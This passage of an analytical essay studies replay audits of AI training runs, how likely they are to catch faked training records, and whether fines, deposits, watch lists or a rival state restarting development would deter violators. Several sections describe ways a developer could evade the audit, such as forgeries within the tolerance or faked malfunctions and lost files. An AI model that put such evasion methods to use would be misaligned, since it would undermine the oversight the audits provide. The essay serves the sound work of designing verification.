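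The same tolerance failed against a better forgery, a confident but false answer to the right question. The check accepted this answer in 26 of 29 trials with one repetition of the workflow and in 27 of 29 with five. The check used the median distance between the submitted answer and the repetitions. Extra repetitions made the estimate of that distance more precise, but the distance was still within the tolerance.

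He then tried a tolerance that depended on how much the repetitions differed. With five repetitions, this caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best fixed tolerance that also rejected no honest answers caught only 9. But with three repetitions, the adjustable tolerance wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers, because three results were too few to estimate the normal variation.

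"Sample size" in his title means the number of times the inspector repeats one computation, not the number of different segments it replays. If a forged segment lies within the tolerance, replaying it ten times will not expose it. If some honest segments are much noisier than others, an inspector who measures the noise for each segment can use a narrower tolerance on the less noisy ones. The exact rates don't apply to training, because honest repetitions of a training computation differ far less than two free-text answers do.

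### Mismatches that look like malfunctions

Catching a violation deters only if the inspector can hold the developer responsible for it. The accused developer will say that a chip failed, and this may well be true. The audit with a tolerance of 3 and 11 replays accuses violators 11.8 percent of the time and honest developers 1.5 percent of the time. If one developer in twenty cheats, only about 30 percent of this audit's alarms come from cheats. With the two-replay rule, the share rises to 59 percent.

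Successful deterrence makes false alarms harder to handle. If hardly anyone cheats, nearly every alarm is false, so an inspector who judges each case on the probabilities will accept the developer's excuse. A developer that foresees this can cheat. The inspector therefore has to commit in advance to how it will respond to an unexplained mismatch, much as it has to commit to the replay rate.

An inspector can forgive one unexplained mismatch in each audit and accuse at the second. This protects honest developers well but requires many more replays. In the standing example with no false alarms, 6 replays have an 11.4 percent chance of drawing at least one fake but only a 0.5 percent chance of drawing two. Raising the chance of drawing two to the 10 percent threshold would take 28 replays. If honest replays mismatch 0.1 percent of the time, an audit of 28 replays would falsely accuse a developer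 in about 0.04 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent if the inspector accused at the first mismatch.

Missing files raise the same difficulty, because a developer that has faked a segment could claim to have lost its checkpoint. In Alimoğlu's protocol, the check returns "unavailable" if nobody supplies the record in time, but this result doesn't distinguish between a refusal, a network failure and a mistake by the inspector. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, count a file that the developer fails to supply against the developer, and treat the audit as inconclusive if the inspector's own software is at fault.

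The developer controls its own storage, so making it responsible for lost files gives it a reason to keep backups. If the inspector excused lost files, a violator could "lose" every faked segment that the inspector drew, and p would fall to zero. When a fault in the inspector's system makes a result inconclusive, the inspector should replay the same segment once the fault is fixed. Otherwise, a violator that could provoke such faults would escape detection.

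The timing of fault reports can also help the inspector tell excuses from real malfunctions. The developer could log hardware faults as they occur and commit to the log before the random draw. It could then cite a fault it had already reported, but could not invent one after learning which segments the inspector chose. A violator might respond by reporting faults on all its faked segments in advance, so the inspector would also have to replay some of the reported segments and treat an unusually high fault rate as suspicious. The log would not help an honest developer with a silent error, which corrupts the record without being detected by the hardware. The inspector therefore still has to allow some unexplained mismatches, and a violator can hide faked segments within that allowance.

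## Is the penalty large enough, and would it be imposed?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a caught violator loses nine times what it hoped to gain. A company or state that breaks a rule on AI training might lose much less. The law caps a company's penalty, and a court may impose less than the cap. States have no court above them, so what a caught state loses depends on how the injured side responds.

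### Maximum fines for companies

The European Union's AI Act has by far the largest fines of the current laws. Companies that provide general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

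California's SB 53 has a far lower cap of $1 million per violation, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity (AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026).

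None of these laws requires replay audits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach that relies on companies to disclose their practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. A company that faked a training record might still break the law, for instance by giving the record to the European Commission in response to a request for information.

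The table shows the detection probability at which a violation is no longer profitable, for some hypothetical gains. If the company keeps its gain after detection, this threshold is the gain divided by the fine. "None" means that even certain detection would not deter the company.

| Maximum fine | $500,000 gain, kept | $30 million gain, kept | $300 million gain, kept | $300 million gain, lost on detection |
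|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, company with a $20 billion turnover: $600 million | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 33% |
| California, or a first violation in New York: $1 million | 50% | None | None | 99.7% |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 17% | None | None | 99% |

In the example run of 1,000 segments with 20 fakes, the EU fine would deter a violation worth $300 million with 34 replays if the company keeps its gain, or 20 if it loses it. At a 10 percent detection probability, the same fine deters a company that keeps its gain only if that gain is $60 million or less. In California, the Attorney General would have to prove 300 separate violations for the fines to match a $300 million gain, because each fine is capped at $1 million. That cap may be adequate for a late report or a missing document, but it is far too low for a violation that yields a valuable model.

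A cap based on turnover grows with the company, but with a delay. If turnover tripled from $20 billion to $60 billion in a year, the maximum fine would still be $600 million, only 1 percent of the new turnover. A young company with large investments and few sales might face a maximum fine of only €15 million, even if its model were very valuable.

A daily penalty would grow with the length of the violation. A discussion draft from two members of the US Congress in June 2026 proposed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation lasting 100 days could then cost $100 million, and one lasting 600 days could cost as much as the EU fine in the example. The draft would also require large developers to hire independent auditors every six months and give them full access to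 records, staff and systems. They could in principle use that access to replay training, although the draft would have them check whether the company follows its own safety plan.

### What a caught company would actually lose

A company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 million makes $300 million from a violation and is then fined $600 million. It can pay only the $400 million it has, which leaves it $100 million worse off than if it had complied. Deterring the violation therefore takes a detection probability of at least 300/400, or 75 percent, instead of the 50 percent that would be enough if the company could pay the full fine. Raising the fine to $6 billion would not lower this threshold. If the owners have already moved the $300 million out of reach, they risk only the original $100 million, and no detection probability deters them.

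A $600 million fine would probably bankrupt few of the largest developers, but they may not have to pay all of it. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it. If a company expects to be fined 60 percent of the $600 million maximum, with a 70 percent chance that the court upholds the fine, its expected fine after detection is $252 million. A company that would keep a $300 million gain from the violation after detection would then violate even if it were certain of getting caught.

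Delay also reduces the penalty. For a company that discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $600 million fine in five years is worth about $373 million today, which raises the threshold for a kept gain of $300 million from 50 to 81 percent. A fine in ten years is worth $231 million today, less than the gain, so it no longer deters. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft EU rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. A long limit leaves time for further replays, but the fine deters a company less if it expects regulators to use all of that time.

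Political pressure may matter more than any of this. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, and Donald Trump, the US president, warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports this alongside a letter in which researchers and campaign groups argued that the regime's credibility depends on regulators using the penalties where appropriate. One of the letter's organisers expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

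The Commission began in late August by sending formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests come before formal proceedings, so they are evidence that the Commission is willing to investigate, but little evidence of how large a fine it would impose, or on whom.

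### Deposits, market access and chips

A regulator could deal with a company that can't or won't pay by having the money set aside first. The blockchain developers in Zhao and colleagues' protocol do this by posting a stake before training. An AI company could leave a deposit with a neutral party, which would hand it over to the regulator if an audit confirmed a violation. The company could not spend or hide the money in the meantime, and the regulator would not have to wait years to collect it.

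If the company keeps its gain, the deposit must be at least G/p, the gain divided by the probability of detection. Deterring a violation that gains the company $300 million takes a $600 million deposit if the detection probability is 50 percent, and a $3 billion deposit if it is 10 percent. Honest companies also bear the cost of tying up this money. If that cost is 5 percent a year, holding the smaller deposit for a year costs $30 million and holding the larger one costs $150 million.

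More replays would cost much less than a larger deposit. In the standing run, raising the detection probability from just over 10 percent to 50 percent takes 28 extra replays, or 2.8 percent of the training computation. For a run that cost $500 million, those replays would cost about $14 million, and the smaller deposit they allow would save $120 million. An honest company would therefore prefer the more thorough audit, provided that the extra replays didn't raise many false alarms.

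Stan reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. For a hypothetical company that makes $1.2 billion a year in profit there, a six-month ban would cost as much as the $600 million fine. Imposing both penalties would lower the threshold for a $300 million kept gain from 50 to 25 percent. But a ban also hurts the company's customers, and the more people rely on a model, the harder it is for a regulator to withdraw it.

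Taking away a violator's licence to train large models, or some of its chips, can also reduce the gain that the violator keeps. The inspector can't recover every copy of a forbidden model, but a copy is of little commercial use without chips to run it. If losing chips halved that gain, the $600 million fine would deter with a 40 percent chance of detection. This works only if the violator can't rent chips elsewhere, and only for capabilities that need many chips. A model that finds weaknesses in software could do a lot of damage on a small number of them.

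### Stricter audits after a violation

When the law caps fines, an inspector can still make future audits depend on past behaviour. Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) analysed this for pollution control. American regulators rarely inspected firms or imposed large fines, yet firms appeared to comply much of the time. In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups according to their records and inspects one group more strictly. A firm caught violating moves to the stricter group and can return by complying. Harrington showed that a firm may then comply some of the time even though the expected fine is smaller than the cost of compliance.

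Suppose a developer can gain $300 million from a violation in each of many training runs. If caught, it keeps the gain but pays a $600 million fine. The inspector puts developers with good records on a normal list, where a violation in any run has a 10 percent chance of being detected. A detected violation moves the developer to a watch list, where the chance is 45 percent. After each clean audit there, the inspector returns the developer to the normal list with a probability of 10 percent.

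In a single run, violating gains the developer $240 million on the normal list and $30 million on the watch list. But violating on the watch list makes the developer less likely to return to the normal list, where the gain is much larger. A developer that violates in every run averages $105 million per run, while one that violates only on the normal list averages $120 million. Complying on the watch list is therefore more profitable, even though the detection probability there is below the one-run threshold of 50 percent.

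This developer spends half its time on each list and so violates in half its runs. In the running example, the two lists require roughly 6 and 30 replays, an average of 18. If the inspector instead replayed 18 segments of every run, the detection probability would be about 31 percent and the developer would violate every time. Using the two lists therefore halves violations for the same amount of replay.

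The scheme works poorly against a developer that needs only one forbidden model. Such a developer can violate once while on the normal list, for an average profit of $240 million, and comply from then on. Being on the watch list would barely affect it, because it plans no further violations. Harrington's approach works better against repeated offences, such as regularly training on forbidden data, than against a single attempt to develop a dangerous capability.

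The watch list may also be useful when evidence is ambiguous. An inspector who finds an unexplained mismatch could move the developer to the list without accusing it of anything. Extra replays would harm an honest developer less than a mistaken fine would, so the inspector could act on weaker evidence.

### After one state catches another

In *After Detection—What?*, Iklé (1961) argued that work on arms control had concentrated on discovering violations and neglected what would happen next. The risk of discovery alone does not deter a government. It compares what it would gain from the violation with what it would lose from the injured side's reaction, and it may expect to discourage or withstand that reaction.

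The injured government often has reasons not to punish a violation. Rearming is expensive, sanctions hurt its own exporters, and its leaders may not want to admit that a treaty they championed has failed. Germany announced conscription in March 1935, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a larger fleet than the treaty did. Better detection would not have helped, since Germany had announced the violation itself.

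Once an injured state learns of a violation, it will respond only if responding leaves it better off than tolerating the violation. A violator can anticipate this choice, so the prospect of detection does not deter a violation that the state would tolerate.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single state can misuse the verification system. This safeguard can also block a response to a real violation. If three parties must agree and each independently does so 80 percent of the time, they will act on about half of confirmed violations. The safeguard may still be worthwhile, but the audit then has to be about twice as likely to detect a violation to keep the same deterrent effect.

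The response also has to come in time. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Daley recommends that states agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Agreeing in advance reduces argument about whether to respond, but it does not force a government to carry out a response that would harm its own interests.

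### Resuming development as the punishment

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a response that the injured state would want to carry out. Two rival states agree to stop advancing their most capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One is six months ahead of the other. Either might secretly resume development, and if the other finds out soon enough, it can resume too. Each state's payoff depends on both choices:

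| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. Each state expects half of that extra value if both pause or both advance, and all of it if it advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each state gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

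Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both waited. If monitoring reveals one state's secret programme, the other gets 1.0 by restarting its own and 0.6 by continuing to wait. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but the extra spending and risk reduce its payoff by 0.8. The threat to restart is credible because the injured state would benefit from carrying it out.

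With the same numbers, a successful secret advance gains 0.7 over mutual restraint (3.2 − 2.5), and a detected one loses 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0). The deterrence threshold is therefore 0.7/2.2, or a 32 percent chance that the rival discovers the advance within the response window, the time in which restarting would still restore the rival's position.

At that threshold, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. In this example, neither state would accept enough monitoring to give much better protection. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings per month that it would produce while a state was cheating. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 times that rate, and cooperating raises it by only 1.5, so each state will accept at most 0.056 findings per month. With a 12-month window, the 32 percent threshold requires 0.032 findings per month, and the maximum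 of 0.056 gives about a 49 percent chance of timely detection. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would require 0.19 findings per month and lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperating.

### The shrinking response window

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, even while both states keep their most capable AI frozen. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A state that starts cheating late in the pause can therefore use more chips than one that starts at the beginning, and it catches up with its paused rival faster. The rival has less time to respond, even though its visible lead is the same.

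| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required chance of detection stays at 32 percent, but the monitors have less time to achieve it. In month 18.9 of the pause, when this window has shrunk to 6.9 months, the payoff from cooperation falls below the 1.0 that each state gets from racing, and cooperation stops being worthwhile. By month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but both states would refuse to pay for it.

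If monitoring costs half as much, the states can cooperate until month 31.8. By then so little of the 36-month pause remains that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, and Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the states can't cooperate even at the start. A slow response also shortens the agreement. If restarting takes one month after a finding, cooperation ends in month 14.8, and if it takes two, in month 10.9. The effect is the same if a government spends those months debating the evidence.

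These dates depend heavily on how far apart the rivals are. In the main example, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this share shrinks as it catches up. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost the states would never reach an agreement.

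If an agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety research in addition to a pause, and monitors can verify this, cooperating becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's illustration, this extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

The dates are not forecasts. Gan states that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and the other payoffs are also illustrative. He also treats falling behind during the pause as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

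The threat to restart is credible only if the race is tolerable, so the states most afraid of a race may be the least able to threaten one. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the injured state would rather wait than restart once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 percent, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fear of a response. With the risks from Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat then becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the states can cooperate only from that point until month 10.4.

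Gan also models monitoring broadly, as anything that might uncover a secret advance, and every finding in the game is true and public. Replay audits could provide some of this monitoring, but only for declared runs.

Where replay does apply, inspectors must audit more often as the window shrinks. Suppose they audit every three months, with an independent 15 percent chance of detecting an ongoing violation each time. A state that starts cheating just after an audit faces three more within a 12-month window, for a 39 percent chance of detection. That is enough to deter it under Gan's payoffs. A year into the pause, the window is 8.6 months, and only two audits on the same schedule fit into it. The chance of timely detection falls to 28 percent, which is below the threshold for deterrence.

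## What if violators are not rational and risk-neutral?

The deterrence threshold G/(G + L) applies to a violator that knows its chance of being caught, acts as a single decision-maker and cares only about its average payoff. Few AI developers or governments will fit that description exactly. Some departures let an inspector deter violations with fewer replays than the formula gives, others require more, and a few make deterrence impossible.

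### Violators who avoid risk or seek it

Offer people a coin toss to win or lose the same sum. A risk-averse person declines, a risk-seeking person accepts, and a risk-neutral person doesn't mind either way. Becker's utility function U, which turns money into satisfaction, can represent all three attitudes. If complying has a utility of 0, violating is worth (1 − p)U(G) + pU(−L), and the threshold becomes

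p* = U(G) / (U(G) − U(−L)).

For a risk-neutral party U(x) is just x, which gives the old formula. A common alternative is exponential utility, U(x) = (1 − e^(−rx))/r, where r is positive for a risk-averse party and negative for a risk-seeking one. The threshold is then

p* = (1 − e^(−rG)) / (e^(rL) − e^(−rG)).

A party with r = 0.1 would pay about 1.2 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 5. A party with r = −0.1 would have to receive about 1.2 before it gave the coin toss up. With a gain of 1, their thresholds are:

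| Loss | Risk-averse (r = 0.1) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (r = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.1% | 10% | 15.1% |
| 19 | 1.6% | 5% | 11.0% |
| 99 | 0.0005% | 1% | 9.5% |

In the standing run of 1,000 segments with 20 fakes and a loss of 9, the inspector needs 4 replays to deter the risk-averse party, 6 to deter the risk-neutral one and 9 to deter the risk-seeking one. An inspector who assumes risk neutrality but faces the risk-seeking party therefore needs only three more replays.

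A harsher penalty works much less well against the risk-seeking party. Raising the loss from 9 to 99 cuts the number of replays needed to deter a risk-neutral party from 6 to 1, but the number needed for the risk-seeking party falls only from 9 to 5. With this utility function, no penalty brings the risk-seeking party's threshold below 9.5 percent, because each extra unit of loss hurts it less than the one before. Becker's approach of making up for less detection with harsher penalties therefore mostly fails with such a party.

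### When complying feels like losing

A developer that expects to lose a race may gamble on a forbidden training run. If it would go out of business anyway, a penalty would add little to its losses. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward, because losing by two goals is hardly worse than losing by one.

A second reason comes from psychology. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present position or what they expected. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the last. People therefore tend to avoid risk when they have something to gain and take risks when they are trying to escape a loss.

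In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters of prospect theory from choices that 25 graduate students made between gambles with stated odds. A gain of x was worth x^0.88, and a loss of x was worth −2.25 times x^0.88. For a developer that takes compliance as its reference point, an undetected violation is a gain of 1 and a detected one is a loss of 9. This developer is deterred if the probability of detection is above 6.0 percent.

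Now suppose the developer had expected to keep level with a rival, and complying leaves it 1 behind. Complying is then a loss of 1, an undetected violation brings the developer level at 0, and a detected violation is a loss of 10. The differences between the payoffs are the same as before, but the threshold rises to 1/10^0.88, or 13.2 percent, so deterring this developer takes seven replays instead of the four needed for the first.

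In prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, which has the opposite effect. On the 1992 estimates, they treat a 10 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 17 percent. This lowers the threshold from 6.0 to about 1.7 percent for the developer that takes compliance as its reference point, and from 13.2 to about 6.6 percent for the one that feels it is losing. In this example, the overweighting almost cancels the effect of the race.

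Lowering the replay rate on that basis would be unwise, because a company's board can hire people to work out the odds. That would remove the overweighting but not the board's fear of losing the race, so a cautious inspector should plan for the 13 percent.

### The detection probability a violator believes in

A developer acts on its own estimate of the detection probability, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the inspector runs 6 replays and the comparison exposes every fake the inspector draws, so the true probability is 11.4 percent. A developer that is confident in its forgeries may think they will pass half the comparisons. It then estimates its risk at 5.9 percent and expects to gain 0.41 by cheating, so the audit doesn't deter it, although cheating will lose it 0.14 on average. Deterring it would take 11 replays, as many as if its forgeries really did pass half the comparisons.

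If a developer misjudges its chance of being caught, announcing the replay rate corrects only part of the error. The developer learns how many segments the inspector will replay, but still has to guess how often the comparison detects a forged one. The inspector could have independent experts forge segments, and then it could publish how many it caught without revealing how.

A risk-neutral developer that is unsure of the detection probability will act on the average of its guesses. Suppose it thinks the comparison is equally likely to be weak, with a 2 percent chance of catching a violation, or strong, with a 20 percent chance. The average is 11 percent, just enough to deter it. But each undetected violation is evidence that the comparison is weak. After two, the developer should put the risk of the next at 9.2 percent, which is below the threshold, and after five at 6.8 percent. A violation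 committed for some exceptional gain can therefore lead to others that the audit would have deterred at the outset.

Offenders seem to learn in a similar way. According to a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, quoted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), experienced offenders see less risk of punishment than novices and people who have never offended. Those who have avoided arrest may also be more skilled, so their lower estimates are not necessarily mistakes.

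A government might hope that a harsh penalty alone will convince developers they are being watched closely. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested whether people infer a higher chance of detection from a harsher sanction, in an online experiment with 675 people. In each group of three, one player could take a donation of about €9 intended for the German Red Cross. Another had chosen the chance of detecting the theft, from five levels between 25 and 85 percent. The potential thief saw the sanction but not the chance of detection, and earned money for correctly guessing that chance at each of four possible sanctions.

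When a player chose the sanction, groups with harsher sanctions also tended to have more detection. The potential thieves did not expect this. Between the mildest and the harshest sanction, their average guess about detection rose by only 2.5 and 3.0 percentage points in the two versions where players chose the sanction, and fell by 5.3 points where a computer drew it at random. Individual guesses varied, with 34 percent of the potential thieves expecting more detection with harsher sanctions, 33 percent expecting less, and the rest expecting no change or giving guesses without a clear pattern.

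Harsher sanctions still reduced theft in the experiment, but players did not take them as a sign that detection was more likely. Strangers playing once for small sums had little information about the chance of detection, whereas an AI company could study an inspector's budget and past cases. Even so, the result gives a government reason to announce the replay rate rather than leave developers to infer it from the fine.

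### When the person who gains is not the one who pays

A company may lose nine times what it gains from a violation, but the employees who falsify its training records may have proportionally less to lose. Suppose a team leader would earn a promotion worth 1 to them from a forbidden run and would lose 2 if dismissed. The leader's threshold is 1/3, so deterring them takes 20 replays, whereas 6 are enough to deter a company that acts as a single decision-maker. Raising the company's fine helps deter the leader only if it leads the company to supervise its staff better or punish them more heavily.

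Companies don't always punish misconduct severely. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that executives who mainly want to avoid publicity may prefer a warning letter or a smaller bonus to a dismissal, which can lead to a lawsuit. If the team leader expects only a warning, with a penalty of 0.2, the threshold rises to 83 percent, and the inspector would need about 85 replays. The same paper adds that many employees don't report wrongdoing because they believe that their organisation can't or won't act on it.

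That silence matters because divided interests can also help the inspector. If ten people have to know about a forgery, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the violation has an 18 percent chance of being exposed, the same as with 10 replays. Protecting whistleblowers and penalising individuals who sign false records would put more of the risk on the people who make the decision.

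A government's intelligence agency might gain a new capability from a violation while exporters bear the sanctions. The agency's leaders may not care much about the exporters, and other ministries may not know about the programme. An inspector who estimates the loss to the whole country will then overestimate the loss to the people who chose the violation.

### Setting a replay rate without knowing the gain or the loss

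An inspector will rarely know G or L. If it can bound them, it can plan for the worst case, which is the largest plausible gain combined with the smallest plausible loss. Suppose the gain is between 1 and 3 and the loss is between 6 and 12. The worst case then has a threshold of 3/9, or 33 percent, and requires 20 replays. If the inspector planned for the middle values of 2 and 9 instead, it would run only 10 replays and fail to deter some developers.

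Planning for the worst case becomes expensive when a few developers are very hard to deter. The inspector can then weigh the cost of more replays against the violations they would prevent. Imagine a population in which 60 percent of developers would lose 19 times their gain, 25 percent would lose 9 times, 10 percent would lose 3 times and 4 percent would lose only as much as they gain. The last 1 percent will cheat whatever the detection probability. If a caught violation does no harm and a replay costs 1, the inspector's average cost per run is:

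| Replays | Developers deterred | Cost if an undetected violation does 500 of harm | Cost if it does 1,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 191 | 379 |
| 6 | 85% | 72 | 139 |
| 15 | 95% | 33 | 52 |
| 34 | 99% | 36 | 39 |

If the harm is 500, the inspector should stop at 15 replays, which leaves 5 percent of developers undeterred. If the harm is 1,000, it should run 34. No number of replays deters the last 1 percent, which might include a state that doesn't mind exposure or a company that keeps a gain larger than its fine. The audit can only detect their violations.

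Developers may also differ in conscience. Friehe and colleagues give each person a moral cost of offending, m, the discomfort of doing wrong. In the terms used here, a party violates if m is less than G − p(G + L), where p is the probability of being caught that it believes it faces. If G is 1, L is 9 and moral costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the population violates when p is 5 percent, and a tenth when p is 9 percent. An audit that falls short of the threshold can therefore still prevent many violations, though it would prevent none in a population without moral costs.

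### Laboratory inspection games

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran a laboratory experiment with 196 people in Leipzig to test Tsebelis's claim that a harsher penalty reduces inspections but not violations. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Some of them could then steal from one another over 30 rounds, and each theft gained the thief 5 and cost the victim 10. Each potential thief faced an inspector, who could pay 5 to check them and received 10 for catching a theft.

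A caught thief kept the 5 but paid a penalty of 6 in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. One group began with the low penalty and the other with the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
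| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors responded to the penalty, but much less than the theory predicts, and thefts fell by about 20 percentage points when the theory predicts no change. On this evidence, Tsebelis was right about the direction in which inspectors adjust but wrong that their adjustment cancels the effect of the penalty.

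With the high penalty, the deterrence threshold was an inspection rate of 20 percent, above which theft was unprofitable on average. Inspectors checked well above that rate, so thieves lost an average of roughly 4 points per theft in one group and 7 in the other. A third to a half of the potential thieves stole anyway. With the low penalty, theft was profitable on average, but many still refrained. Crossing the threshold changed how often people stole, but the change was far smaller than the complete switch from violation to compliance that the formula implies.

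Part of the explanation may be that the players didn't know the inspection rate. After each round they learned only what their own inspector and the other potential thief in their group had done. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) found that people learn slowly in such games. It also has 196 subjects and probably draws on the same data. Neither paper tests inspector leadership, where the inspector announces the rate before the inspected party decides.

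Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who decide whether to steal by weighing the average profit from stealing, estimated from past inspections, against a random number. With no randomness, the simulation matches the theory, and the penalty has no effect on theft. When the random number counts for about half of the decision, the results resemble those from the laboratory. A second model, in which players misjudge the inspection rate but otherwise decide correctly, didn't fit the laboratory results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfectly rational. The simulations make that plausible, but Rauhut and Junker chose the amount of randomness that best matched data they already had, and other kinds of error might match just as well.

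The theory also predicts that rewarding inspectors more for catching violations should reduce violations without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 new subjects. Violations fell, as predicted, but inspections rose too. So, as in the earlier experiment, people responded to their own incentives more directly than the theory predicts. The follow-up extends the first result but doesn't independently replicate it, because it comes from the same researcher and uses a similar game.

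*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for those who comply. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations in their game while bonuses increase them. Bonuses have this effect if the inspector has to pay them, because each check of an honest party then costs more and the inspector checks less. Fines did reduce violations in the experiment. In a related study of employers and workers who met repeatedly (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), rewards and sanctions were equally effective against shirking when employers could use them only after an inspection. Rewards worked better when employers could give them at any time.

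This makes rewarding clean replay audits, for example with faster permission to sell a model, more promising than the simple theory suggests. If the reward comes from a treaty fund rather than the inspector's budget, the inspector also has no reason to cut back on checks.

Laboratory subjects, like AI developers, face an opponent who is also making choices, but they differ from developers in most other respects. They play for a few euros, decide alone and within minutes, and have no lawyers or engineers to advise them. A company would probably make fewer random errors than the subjects in Leipzig did, but it might also be better at finding ways around the audit.

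### Tax audits and policing

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) tested audits outside the laboratory in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a study of income tax in Denmark. The researchers observed 42,784 taxpayers in 2007 and 2008, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves.

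The threshold model predicts that more people will comply when they believe detection is more likely. The experiment supports this, since announcing a high probability of a future audit raised tax revenue substantially. Letter recipients were chosen at random, so differences in honesty between the groups can't explain the effect.

Kleven and colleagues also found that people evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of the income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported to the authorities. Such reports make a false return easy to expose. According to the NBER summary, Denmark's low overall evasion is due more to this reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

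A training record kept only by the developer is more like income that nobody else reports. Logs from a chip's own security hardware, or from devices on the data centre's network, could provide the independent check that an employer's report provides for wages. If the comparison holds, independent logs might improve compliance more than a higher replay rate would, because they would make a fake easier to recognise in every segment the inspector draws. However, taxpayers are numerous and individually weak, and they face an authority that can reliably collect what they owe, whereas a state that breaks a treaty does not.

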